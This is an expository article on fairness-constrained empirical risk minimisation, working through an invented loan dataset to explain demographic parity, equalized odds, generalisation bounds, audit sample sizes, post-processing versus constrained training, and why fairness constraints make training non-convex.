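# Empirical risk minimisation under fairness constraints, and how it behaves on corrupted data

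## Empirical risk minimisation and the group fairness measures

Fair empirical risk minimisation trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes, to make few errors on past data while keeping a chosen difference between groups of people within a limit. Banks use classifiers to grant loans, employers use them to screen applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) surveys these uses and the harm a skewed classifier can do in each. A classifier trained for accuracy alone can treat groups very differently without anyone intending it. Researchers therefore add the limit to the training problem as a fairness constraint, and have proved theorems about how accurate and fair the resulting classifier will be. Many of those theorems assume sound training data, but real records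 contain wrong labels, wrong group entries and sometimes examples that an attacker planted.

### Learning from past loans

A lender might want to predict which applicants will repay. Its training examples are records of past loans, each a triple (X, A, Y). The features X might include income, payment history and the size of the loan. A is the applicant's protected group. People in the same group share a value of an attribute, such as sex or race, and the lender compares outcomes between groups. The label Y is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if they defaulted. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) use much the same loan case in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* and point out that X may contain the group itself or something that often goes with it, such as a postcode.

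A classifier h turns features into a prediction, and here h(X) = 1 means that the lender approves the loan. The lender cannot search every possible rule, so it fixes a hypothesis class H in advance. H is the set of classifiers from which the learner may choose, such as all linear threshold rules or all decision trees of a certain depth.

The quantity the lender cares about is the true risk, the probability of a wrong prediction on a fresh applicant:

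R(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y]

Nobody can compute this without knowing the whole population. What the lender can compute is the empirical risk, the share of its n past examples that h gets wrong:

R̂(h) = (1/n) × (number of examples i with h(Xᵢ) ≠ Yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the member of H with the lowest average loss on the training data, here R̂. It makes sense when there are enough examples for the richness of H and the records come from the population the lender will later face.

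Counting errors in this way amounts to using the 0-1 loss, under which a correct prediction costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. It is an awkward thing to minimise. Most classifiers compute a real-valued score f(X) and predict 1 when the score is positive. A small change in f usually leaves every decision where it was, so the error count stays flat and then jumps, and an algorithm that improves f by small steps gets no hint of which way to go. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate, a smoother function put in place of the count. Write s = +1 for an applicant who repaid and s = −1 for one who defaulted, and let m = s × f(X). This number, the margin, is positive when the decision is right, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side. The losses are then:

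- 0-1 loss: 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0
- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)
- logistic loss: log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

An applicant with m = 2 has a hinge loss of 0 and a logistic loss of 0.13. At m = −1, the losses are 2 and 1.31. Both functions are convex, meaning a straight line between any two points on the curve never runs below the curve. If f is linear, the whole training objective is convex too, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global minimum. This is not guaranteed for neural networks.

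A surrogate loss doesn't always track the number of errors, though. An applicant with m = −10 has a hinge loss of 11, the same as the total for eleven applicants on the boundary, but counts as only one error under the 0-1 loss. A single badly wrong record can therefore greatly change a classifier trained on the hinge loss.

### How the lowest average error can fail a group

Here is an invented set of 1,000 past loans, 800 to members of a larger group and 200 to members of a smaller one. The only feature is a credit score in three bands.

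| Credit score | Larger group, repaid | Larger group, defaulted | Smaller group, repaid | Smaller group, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 450 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Middle | 30 | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| Low | 20 | 150 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the hypothesis class contains four rules: approve no one, approve only high scores, approve high and middle scores, and approve everyone. Approving only high scores makes 160 mistakes, because it refuses 90 people who would have repaid and approves 70 who defaulted. Approving high and middle scores makes 200 mistakes, approving everyone makes 400, and approving no one makes 600. ERM therefore selects the rule that approves only high scores, which has an empirical risk of 16%.

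That average combines error rates of 13.75% in the larger group and 25% in the smaller. The lower cut-off would reduce the mistakes among the smaller group's 200 members from 50 to 30, but it would add 60 mistakes in the larger group, increasing the total by 40.

The high-only rule doesn't use the group, so deleting the group column would not remove the gap. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejected this approach, called "fairness through unawareness", because other features can usually predict the group. The gap in the table has a further cause, which is that 75% of the smaller group's middle band repaid and only 25% of the larger group's did, so the same score corresponds to different repayment rates in the two groups.

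### The measures

Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a] is the same for every group a.

Equal opportunity holds when every group has the same true positive rate, the share of those who would repay that the lender approves:

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = 1] is the same for every group a.

Equalized odds adds the false positive rate, the share of those who would default that the lender approves anyway:

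P[h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y] is the same for every group a, for both y = 1 and y = 0.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds come from Hardt, Price and Srebro's paper. Each measure's disparity is the gap between groups in the rate it compares. The rates under the high-only rule are as follows.

| Rate | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 510/800 = 63.75% | 70/200 = 35% | 28.75 points |
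| Approved, among those who repaid | 450/500 = 90% | 60/100 = 60% | 30 points |
| Approved, among those who defaulted | 60/300 = 20% | 10/100 = 10% | 10 points |
| Repaid, among those approved | 450/510 = 88.2% | 60/70 = 85.7% | 2.5 points |

The demographic parity disparity is 28.75 points and the equal opportunity disparity is 30 points. Equalized odds involves two rates, and its disparity is usually the larger of the two gaps, which is also 30 points here.

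Conventions for measuring unfairness differ between papers, so a tolerance from one does not always apply in another. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population instead of with the other group. The overall approval rate here is 58%, so by their measure the largest departure from demographic parity is 23 points.

Which rule is fairer depends on the measure. If the lender also approves the middle band, the true positive rates become 96% and 90%, and the equal opportunity disparity falls from 30 points to 6. But the false positive rates become 50% and 20%, so the equalized odds disparity stays at 30 points.

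The last row of the table concerns predictive parity, which holds when approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group: P[Y = 1 | h(X) = 1, A = a] is the same for every a. The high-only rule nearly satisfies this condition. Calibration is a similar condition on scores. For example, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 should repay, whatever their group. The middle band of the table fails any such condition.

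Predictive parity and calibration play only a small part in constrained training, for a technical reason that Agarwal and colleagues give. Their method handles constraints that average the prediction over a fixed set of people, such as all members of a group who repaid. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds have this form. Predictive parity does not, because it averages over the people the classifier approves, and that set changes with the classifier. A lender also cannot generally satisfy all these measures at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that when groups repay at different rates, a score calibrated within each group cannot also satisfy a criterion equivalent to equalized odds unless it predicts perfectly.

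### The perfect classifier

A perfect classifier approves exactly the people who will repay, so its approval rate in each group equals that group's repayment rate, which in the table is 62.5% for the larger group and 50% for the smaller. Its demographic parity disparity is therefore 12.5 points, and any tolerance below that excludes it. To reach exact parity, a lender who could foresee every repayment would have to make at least 25 deliberate mistakes per 1,000 applicants. The way to make the fewest mistakes is to approve 25 members of the smaller group who will default. The same conflict arises wherever repayment rates differ between groups by more than the tolerance.

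A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds even when repayment rates differ between groups, because it approves 100% of those who repay and 0% of those who default in every group.

Hardt and colleagues make this a main argument against demographic parity. They also object that demographic parity permits careless treatment of one group as long as the approval rates match. In the table, a lender could approve exactly the 500 good risks in the larger group and then approve 125 members of the smaller group at random. Both approval rates would be 62.5%, but about half of those 125 would default. Equalized odds forbids this. It also gives the lender a reason to collect better data on the group it predicts worst, because accuracy on that group limits what the lender can achieve on the others. However, a lender can also comply by judging the well-predicted group less accurately, which doesn't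 help the other groups.

The case for equalized odds depends on the labels being correct. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an admissions system at St George's medical school in London that was trained on records of earlier manual screening. The screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, and the system came to link race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance. If Y records what past screeners decided, a classifier that copies them perfectly satisfies equalized odds and reproduces all of their bias. Demographic parity does not use Y, so wrong labels cannot distort the measured disparity, although wrong group records can. This is a real advantage of demographic parity, and Hardt and colleagues' objections to the measure do not refute it.

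### The four-fifths rule

Papers on demographic parity often cite the four-fifths rule from American employment law. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). It is a rule of thumb for hiring and promotion, not lending. The same ratio in the loan table is 55%.

The rule's standing is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion leaves disparate-impact liability in the statute but confines it to practices that suggest intentional discrimination. According to Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal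 Contractor Compliance Framework*, the Labor Department has rescinded its own copy of the guidelines, effective 26 October 2026. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states maintain in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that liability for unjustified disparate impact remains lawful and enforceable.

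The federal opinion treats even race-neutral steps as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. On that reading, an employer who trained a hiring classifier under demographic parity by race would be creating a legal risk.

### Where to intervene

A lender that has chosen a fairness measure can change the data before training (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing), or the predictions afterwards (post-processing). Makhlouf and colleagues use these terms, which are standard in the field.

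Pre-processing alters the examples and then runs ordinary ERM. Reweighing, a common method, weights the examples so that group and repayment are statistically independent in the weighted data. In the loan table, a member of the smaller group who repaid would count 1.2 times and one who defaulted 0.8 times, while the weights in the larger group would be 0.96 and about 1.07. The high-only rule still has the lowest weighted error, 16.8% against 20.7% for the next best rule, so ERM still chooses it and every disparity is unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues similarly reported in 2018 that classifiers trained on transformed data were still substantially unfair in their experiments.

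Post-processing keeps the trained score and changes how the lender acts on it. Hardt and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each group, and where no pair of cut-offs gives matching rates, they choose at random between two cut-offs within a group. The loan table happens to suit this method well. If the lender approves high scores in the larger group and high or middle scores in the smaller, both true positive rates are 90%, both false positive rates are 20%, and mistakes fall to 140. The improvement is possible because the new rule uses the applicant's group, which none of the original four rules did. A lender may not know the applicant's group when deciding, or may not be allowed to use it. In general, post-processing may also miss the most accurate fair classifier.

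In-processing adds the fairness constraint to the training problem. The learner minimises R̂(h) over the h in H whose disparity on the training data is at most a tolerance ε. The lender then needs group records only for past applicants, since the trained classifier can work from the features alone. In the loan example, an equal opportunity constraint with ε = 0.10 excludes the rule that approves only high scores. The learner instead selects the rule that approves high and middle scores, which raises the error from 16% to 20%. Equalized odds with the same tolerance also excludes the high-and-middle rule, leaving only approving everyone or approving no one. Approving everyone is the better of the two, with an error of 40%.

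## The constrained problem and what finite data can guarantee

A lender that trains under a fairness constraint measures the disparity on its past loans, but its decisions will affect future applicants. The problem it would like to solve therefore concerns the whole population. Write D(h) for the disparity of a classifier h in the population and D̂(h) for its disparity on the training data. The population problem is:

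minimise R(h) over h in H, subject to D(h) ≤ ε

The lender can observe neither R nor D, so it solves an empirical version:

minimise R̂(h) over h in H, subject to D̂(h) ≤ ε̂

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018) called this fair empirical risk minimisation in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*. They worked out how far ε̂ should exceed ε when the fairness measure is equal opportunity, and which guarantees then hold for the learned classifier.

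### The consistency theorem

The tolerance needs to be wider than ε because measured disparity varies from sample to sample. Suppose the best classifier in H has a true disparity of exactly ε. Its measured disparity on a particular set of past loans could easily be slightly higher, and a learner that enforced ε on that sample would discard the classifier.

The theorem assumes that H is learnable, meaning that training averages approach population averages for all members of H at once. Formally, there is a bound B(δ, n) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples,

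|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ B(δ, n) for every h in H,

and B shrinks to zero as n grows. B also depends on H, because a richer class has more members that might look better on the sample than they really are. For linear classifiers with bounded weights and a loss such as the hinge loss, B falls at least as fast as 1/√n, so four times the data halves it. It grows only as √ln(1/δ), as Oneto, Donini and Pontil (2019), in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, note, so extra confidence is cheap.

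Equal opportunity compares only people who repaid. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of repaid loans in the two groups. Donini and colleagues set

ε̂ = ε + B(δ, n₁) + B(δ, n₂)

and proved that, with probability at least 1 − 6δ, the learned classifier ĥ satisfies both of these bounds:

- R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 2B(δ, n)
- D(ĥ) ≤ ε + 2[B(δ, n₁) + B(δ, n₂)]

Here h* is the solution of the population problem. The proof uses the fact that, for every classifier in H, each group's true positive rate on the sample lies within that group's B of its population value. The measured disparity therefore lies within B(δ, n₁) + B(δ, n₂) of the population disparity. Any classifier whose population disparity is within ε also meets the widened tolerance ε̂ on the sample, so h* is among the candidates. Since ĥ minimises training error among the candidates, its training error is no higher than that of h*. For each of the two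 classifiers, training error and population error differ by at most B, which gives the 2B in the risk bound. The measured disparity of ĥ is at most ε̂, so its population disparity is at most ε̂ + B(δ, n₁) + B(δ, n₂).

Both excesses vanish as the data grow, so the method is consistent. On a finite sample, however, the lender is guaranteed only a looser limit on disparity than ε. It could instead set ε̂ below ε by the same margin. The argument then gives D(ĥ) ≤ ε, but it compares ĥ with the best classifier under a stricter limit, and H may not contain a useful classifier that meets that limit. The risk bound above has no penalty for the constraint, but this too depends on the setting. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) derives a lower bound on the error of any learner under a demographic parity limit, and finds that the constraint may or may not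 add significantly to the error from having a finite sample.

The smaller group largely determines the fairness bound. The loan table has 500 repaid loans in the larger group and 100 in the smaller. If B equals c/√n for some constant c, the excess in the risk bound is 0.06c and the excess in the fairness bound is 0.29c. The smaller group contributes more than two thirds of the fairness excess. Adding 100 repaid loans from the smaller group would lower that excess to 0.23c, while adding 1,000 from the larger group would lower it only to 0.25c.

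These margins can be wide in practice. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, restate an earlier bound in a form that can be computed from data. For a single classifier fixed before seeing the 500 and 100 repaid loans, the bound allows the true disparity to exceed the measured one by 27 points at 95% confidence. Using those loans to choose the classifier widens the margin. Bastian and colleagues also prove tighter bounds and train a classifier by minimising a weighted sum of the upper bounds on its error and disparity, so the trained classifier comes with a computed bound on each.

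Oneto and colleagues extended the theorem to regression and to more than two groups. Their fairness bound sums a B for each group and outcome range in every comparison, so splitting people into finer groups loosens it because there are more terms and each rests on fewer examples.

### Overfitting to the constraint

A classifier can satisfy the constraint on the training data and violate it on new data, just as it can fit the training labels and predict badly. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, observed this in neural networks trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records that researchers use to predict reoffending. Ordinary ERM and three methods that penalise unfairness all had a larger disparity on test data than on training data, especially when the training set was small. Some of the fairness methods widened this gap between training and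 test disparity, in certain cases to twice that of ERM.

Their bounds are smallest when the groups are equally large, so they also tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 examples and sex as the protected attribute, test disparity fell from 0.026 to 0.003 for one method and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another. A third barely improved, from 0.136 to 0.126. These figures measure disparity on test data, not the gap between training and test disparity, so balancing may have changed what the networks learned as well as how well their fairness carried over to new data.

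Some of this disparity is unavoidable. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that learning from a finite sample can produce a disparity between subgroups even when the data contain no noise and a perfectly fair and accurate solution exists, so no fairness guarantee can hold for every distribution. This is consistent with the bound of Donini and colleagues, which becomes useless when one group has very few examples.

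### Why exact parity is out of reach

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) points out that a sample seldom allows ε to be set to zero. Suppose two people in one group repaid and three in the other. The true positive rate can then be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. The two rates are equal only when the classifier approves all five of these people or none of them.

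Larger samples don't remove the problem. If the groups have 500 and 100 repaid loans, many rates are possible for both. But if the smaller group has 101, the two counts share no factor above 1, and the only rates possible for both are again 0 and 1. A randomised classifier can equalise the rates on the sample, but the population rates will almost certainly still differ a little, and no finite sample can prove that they don't.

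Woodworth and colleagues therefore work with approximate fairness. A classifier is approximately fair, on a sample or in the population, when its equalized odds disparity there is at most ε.

This disparity compares rates within each group, which matters for small groups. Suppose it instead compared shares of the whole population, with a tolerance of 0.1, and that people from the smaller group who would repay made up 1% of applicants. A lender could refuse all of them and change those shares by only 0.01.

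### How many examples it takes to detect a disparity

Checking a finished classifier is easier than training one, and it already needs a lot of data. Woodworth and colleagues' test measures the disparity on n independent examples and signals discrimination if the result exceeds ε/2. Let p be the probability of the rarest combination of group and label. They prove that the test is right with probability above 1 − δ, both for a classifier with no disparity and for one with a disparity of at least ε, if

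n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (ε²p)

For a gap of 0.1, a failure probability of 0.05 and a rarest combination that makes up 5% of the population, the logarithm is ln(640), or about 6.46. The numerator is then 103.4 and the denominator 0.0005, so n must exceed about 207,000. The guarantee does not cover a classifier whose true disparity lies between 0 and 0.1.

This number of examples is sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses inequalities that hold whatever the rates are, and it adds up the failure probabilities of all four combinations. A textbook normal approximation gives a much lower figure. To check the true positive rate alone, with the same threshold and the same 5% limit on errors, about 770 people who repaid in each group are enough. If they make up 5% of the population in each group, that is roughly 15,000 examples. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh,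 Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives such calculations for groups of unequal size, and an auditor should use those to plan a study.

The formula still shows how the required number of examples scales. Halving the gap quadruples it, and halving the share of the rarest combination doubles it. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a sufficient sample size for demographic parity that roughly quadruples when the smaller group's share halves. This steeper growth probably reflects the method of proof, but in both results the requirement grows as the share shrinks.

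Some groups are too small to test. By the calculations in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), if a classifier refuses 40% of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least eight refusals before the test rejects demographic parity at the 5% level. Below a minimum size, which depends on the overall refusal rate, the test would not reject parity even if every member of the group were refused. At a 40% refusal rate, all members of a group of three would be refused by chance 6.4% of the time, which is above the 5% level.

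### Why training has to include the constraint

Hardt and colleagues' post-processing would spare the lender the constrained problem: train for accuracy alone, then correct the result. Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which this fails completely. Half of all applicants repay. There is one feature X, which is 0 or 1, and two groups, A = 0 and A = 1. For a small number q, the group matches the label with probability 1 − q and the feature matches it with probability 1 − 2q. Among people with the same label, X and A are independent. With q = 0.01, the expected counts for 10,000 applicants are:

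| Group A | Feature X | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4,851 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 99 | 49 |
| 0 | 1 | 49 | 99 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4,851 |

The most accurate classifier approves the rows in which most people repaid. Those are the two rows of group 1, so it approves everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0. It makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 1%, and its disparity is 100 percentage points.

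The correction uses only the classifier's prediction and the group, which are identical here. Everyone in a group therefore has the same prediction, and the correction can't separate people who will repay from people who won't. It can only approve some share of each group at random. Equalized odds requires that share to be the same in both groups, so the corrected classifier is wrong half the time.

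Yet the classifier that approves everyone with X = 1 is fair and makes only 200 mistakes, an error of 2%. Its true positive rate is 98% in both groups (4,851 of 4,950 and 49 of 50), and its false positive rate is 2% in both. A learner that had included the constraint in training would have found this classifier.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes that Woodworth and colleagues let the correction use only yes-or-no predictions. In this example, post-processing would recover the fair classifier if it could use the probability of repayment instead. The four rows would score about 0.9998, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.0002, and a cut-off of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0 would approve exactly the people with X = 1.

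Scores don't always help. In another of Woodworth and colleagues' examples, the data are the same but H contains only linear scores that use a single feature. The most accurate of these uses only the group, because the group predicts repayment slightly better than X does. The score then takes one value per group, so the correction fails again. A lender that restricts itself to very simple models could have this problem.

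In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on tables of American census and medical survey data. They picked the model with the most accurate scores, regardless of fairness, and set group cut-offs to meet each tolerance on equalized odds. The result matched or beat every other method they tried, including Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training. They conclude that Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples did not arise in these datasets, probably because methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, produce scores close to the true probabilities. They did not test images or text.

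*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that constrained training does at least as well as post-processing with the same objective and constraint. Cruz and Hardt's experiments suggest that this advantage is often negligible when the scores are good and the lender may use the applicant's group. The lender has to impose the constraint during training if either condition fails, or if it wants a guarantee for every distribution.

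### Why constrained training alone is not enough

Donini and colleagues' fairness bound contains B, which grows with the richness of H. Woodworth and colleagues prove that this dependence is partly a real defect of constrained ERM, not just a result of a loose bound. Their construction contains one classifier that is exactly fair but makes mistakes in every group, and many others that make mistakes only on the members of one group who repaid.

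A lender might use 1,000 past loans, about 50 of them repaid by members of the smaller group, to choose among a million classifiers. One classifier is fair but misclassifies about 18% of all applicants. Each of the others errs only by refusing 18% of the smaller group's members who would repay, and different classifiers refuse different people. Each of these unfair classifiers has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of making no mistakes on the sample, so around 100 of them will make none. A classifier with no mistakes on the sample also has no disparity on it, so constrained ERM chooses one of them, even though its true disparity is 18 points.

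In general, the theorem gives a class for which the true disparity is, with probability at least one half, no smaller than

3 ln((|H| − 1)/5) / (4np)

where |H| is the number of classifiers. This lower bound shrinks as 1/n, whereas the known upper bounds shrink as 1/√n. It therefore proves that richness can hurt, but it doesn't show that the upper bounds are tight. The damage is serious when H is rich compared with the number of examples in the rarest combination of group and label.

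Woodworth and colleagues' remedy is to split the data in half and learn in two steps:

1. On one half, run constrained ERM over H with a small tolerance.
2. On the other half, correct the resulting classifier ĥ by choosing four probabilities of approval, one for each combination of group and prediction. Choose the four that give the fewest errors while keeping the measured disparity within a small tolerance.

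The correction fits only four numbers, however rich H is, and it uses examples that were not used to choose ĥ. A competing classifier that looked perfect by chance on one half of the data will usually show a disparity on the other. The final disparity is at most a constant times √(ln(1/δ)/(np)), with no term for H, so the number of examples needed to reach a disparity of ε is of the same order as the number needed to detect a disparity of that size.

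The richness of H still affects accuracy. Let V be the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. The final error exceeds that of the best exactly fair classifier in H by at most a constant times √((V + ln(1/δ))/(np)). This bound is weak if H has no accurate classifier that is exactly fair. In the loan example, the best classifier that exactly satisfied equalized odds approved everyone and had an error of 40%.

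Step 1 is still necessary because it limits how much error the correction adds. Woodworth and colleagues show that eliminating a disparity of d adds at most d to the error, since the lender can give both groups the lower of the two true positive rates and the higher of the two false positive rates. After step 1, d is small. In their example with the feature X, unconstrained training left d = 1, and the correction ruined the classifier.

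The procedure has drawbacks. The lender must know each applicant's group when it decides, and it may have to approve some applicants at random. Step 1 is also computationally hard for almost any interesting hypothesis class.

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, extended the use of two datasets to constraints in general. They fit the model on a training set and set the multipliers, which are the weights the objective gives to violations of each constraint, on a separate validation set. Their bound on the violation depends on the size of the validation set and the number of constraints, but not on the model's complexity. The method still produces a randomised classifier, but it doesn't need a separate correction for each group. In their experiments, simplified versions without the guarantee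 also satisfied the constraints better on new data.

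## Why fairness constraints are non-convex

Donini and colleagues' consistency theorem describes the classifier that solves the constrained problem, but doesn't explain how to compute it. Without the constraint, linear scores and a surrogate such as the hinge loss give a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. Adding a limit on disparity usually makes the problem non-convex. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, call this the main obstacle to finding the best fair classifier.

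### Four people and one threshold

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex and a ring is not. In symbols, the convexity of a function g means that, for any two points u and v and any weight θ between 0 and 1,

g(θu + (1 − θ)v) ≤ θg(u) + (1 − θ)g(v)

If g is convex, the points where g is at most some limit form a convex set, because the value of g at a point between two others is at most a weighted average of its values at those two. When the loss and the set of allowed classifiers are both convex, the straight line from any allowed classifier to the best one stays inside the set, and the loss never rises along it.

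Fairness constraints can be non-convex even in tiny cases. Suppose group A has two members, with scores 1 and 4, and group B has two, with scores 2 and 3. The classifier accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold t, and the fairness measure is demographic parity.

| Threshold t | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Gap (A minus B) | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
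| From 1 to just below 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −50 points | 50 points |
| From 2 to just below 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| From 3 to just below 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | +50 points | 50 points |
| 4 or above | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 |

The thresholds with zero disparity form three separate intervals. Thresholds of 0.5 and 2.5 are both fair, but their average, 1.5, has a disparity of 50 points.

This matters for a learner that improves its classifier in small steps. Suppose the people with scores 3 and 4 repaid and the other two defaulted. A threshold of 0.5 accepts everyone and makes two mistakes, while 2.5 makes none. Both are fair, but some thresholds between them violate any tolerance below 50 points. If the learner starts at 0.5 and always satisfies the constraint, it will never reach 2.5. In the loan table, equalized odds created a similar gap by ruling out both cut-offs between approving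 everyone and approving no one.

### Steps, subtraction and the two-sided limit

Part of the difficulty is that the gap is computed by counting decisions. In the table, it stays constant within each interval and jumps at t = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. At t = 1.9, the gradient does not indicate that a slightly higher threshold would remove the disparity.

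The 0-1 loss has the same defect, but a convex surrogate fixes it because errors are added up and a sum of convex functions is convex. A disparity subtracts one group's rate from the other's, and the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. Suppose the learner replaces each yes-or-no decision with max(0, score − t), the amount by which the person's score exceeds the threshold, which is convex in t and has no jumps. Group A's average minus group B's is then 0 up to t = 1, rises to 0.5 at t = 2, stays there until t = 3, and falls back to 0 at t = 4. With a tolerance of 0.1, the constraint still allows two separate intervals, thresholds up to 1.2 and thresholds from 3.8 upwards. It also excludes all thresholds between 2 and 3, where the true disparity is zero.

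The subtraction is avoidable. Lohaus and colleagues describe a method that rewrites the gap as

(acceptance rate in A) + (refusal rate in B) − 1

Both rates now have a plus sign. If the scores are linear and a convex surrogate replaces each count, the result is a convex function g, and g ≤ ε is a convex constraint. A lender that only wanted to prevent an advantage for group A could use this constraint alone.

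A limit on disparity bounds the gap g in both directions, so the learner must impose −g ≤ ε as well as g ≤ ε. When g is convex, the added condition keeps the points where g is high and can exclude those around its minimum. For g(u) = u² − 1 and ε = 0, the condition g ≤ 0 allows every u from −1 to 1, while −g ≤ 0 allows only u ≤ −1 and u ≥ 1. Together they leave only the points −1 and 1, which do not form a convex set.

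The second condition is sure to be convex only if −g is a convex function as well. The inequality that defines convexity then holds in both directions, so

g(θu + (1 − θ)v) = θg(u) + (1 − θ)g(v)

and g is linear, apart from a possible constant. Some curved functions happen to give a convex set anyway, such as one that only ever rises in a single variable, but a learner cannot count on this. As Lohaus and colleagues explain, any convex surrogate other than a linear one leaves a problem that is convex in one part and concave in another, because of the absolute value in the constraint. Algorithms for such problems generally come with no guarantee of finding the global minimum.

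This is why early relaxations of the constraint were linear. Donini and colleagues, for example, kept the hinge loss in the objective but used a linear loss in the constraint, which makes the problem convex. A linear constraint compares the groups' average scores instead of their acceptance rates, and the two can differ greatly. In the four-person example, both groups have an average score of 2.5, so a linear constraint would allow every threshold, including the unfair ones.

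### Learning without a fairness constraint is already hard

A non-convex problem can still be easy to solve. In the four-person problem, a learner can simply try one threshold from each row of the table. With many features, there are too many possibilities to check. A linear rule on 20 features, for example, can divide 1,000 applicants into accepted and refused in more than 10⁴¹ ways.

Much of the difficulty comes from minimising classification error, even without fairness constraints. A halfspace is a linear threshold rule, which accepts everyone on one side of a flat boundary. If some halfspace classifies every example correctly, linear programming finds one in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. When no such halfspace exists, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial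 time on every dataset unless P = NP.

That result applies to proper learners, which must return a halfspace. An improper learner may return any rule that predicts well, and the hardness results for improper learners depend on less standard assumptions. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) assumes that a puzzle called random K-XOR is hard. Each constraint picks K variables from a long list of yes-or-no variables and requires either an odd or an even number of them to be "yes". In a large random collection of constraints, even the best assignment satisfies only about half. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a collection from one in which some assignment satisfies a fixed, larger share. If an assignment satisfied every constraint, we could find it by eliminating variables in the ordinary way, but a small share of violated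 constraints seems to make the problem much harder. The best algorithms known at the time needed far more constraints than the assumption allows.

Under this assumption, Daniely proved that for every polynomial-time learner, there are some data on which it cannot reliably do noticeably better than guessing, even though a halfspace with an error of, say, 1% exists. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reached much the same conclusion by assuming that problems such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice are hard. This assumption is better understood, and cryptographers already rely on it.

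The task remains hard, though less so, when the data are well-behaved. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) studied features that follow a standard Gaussian distribution and boundaries that pass through the origin. Under a related cryptographic assumption, they proved that no polynomial-time learner can always get within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the best error, where d is the number of features and c is any positive constant. That margin shrinks as d grows, so the result is much weaker than Daniely's. Efficient algorithms achieve an error within a constant multiple of the best on such data.

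All of this applies to constrained ERM with the 0-1 loss, including the first step of Woodworth and colleagues' two-step procedure, but it doesn't show that the fairness constraints add any difficulty of their own.

### What the fairness constraint adds

Minimising the 0-1 loss is intractable, so Woodworth and colleagues turned to convex losses such as the hinge loss, which is easy to minimise over linear scores when there is no constraint. They first considered requiring equal true and false positive rates at every threshold on the score. For most distributions, no linear score except a constant one can meet that requirement, even approximately. They therefore required equalized odds only for the final decisions, which depend on the sign of the score.

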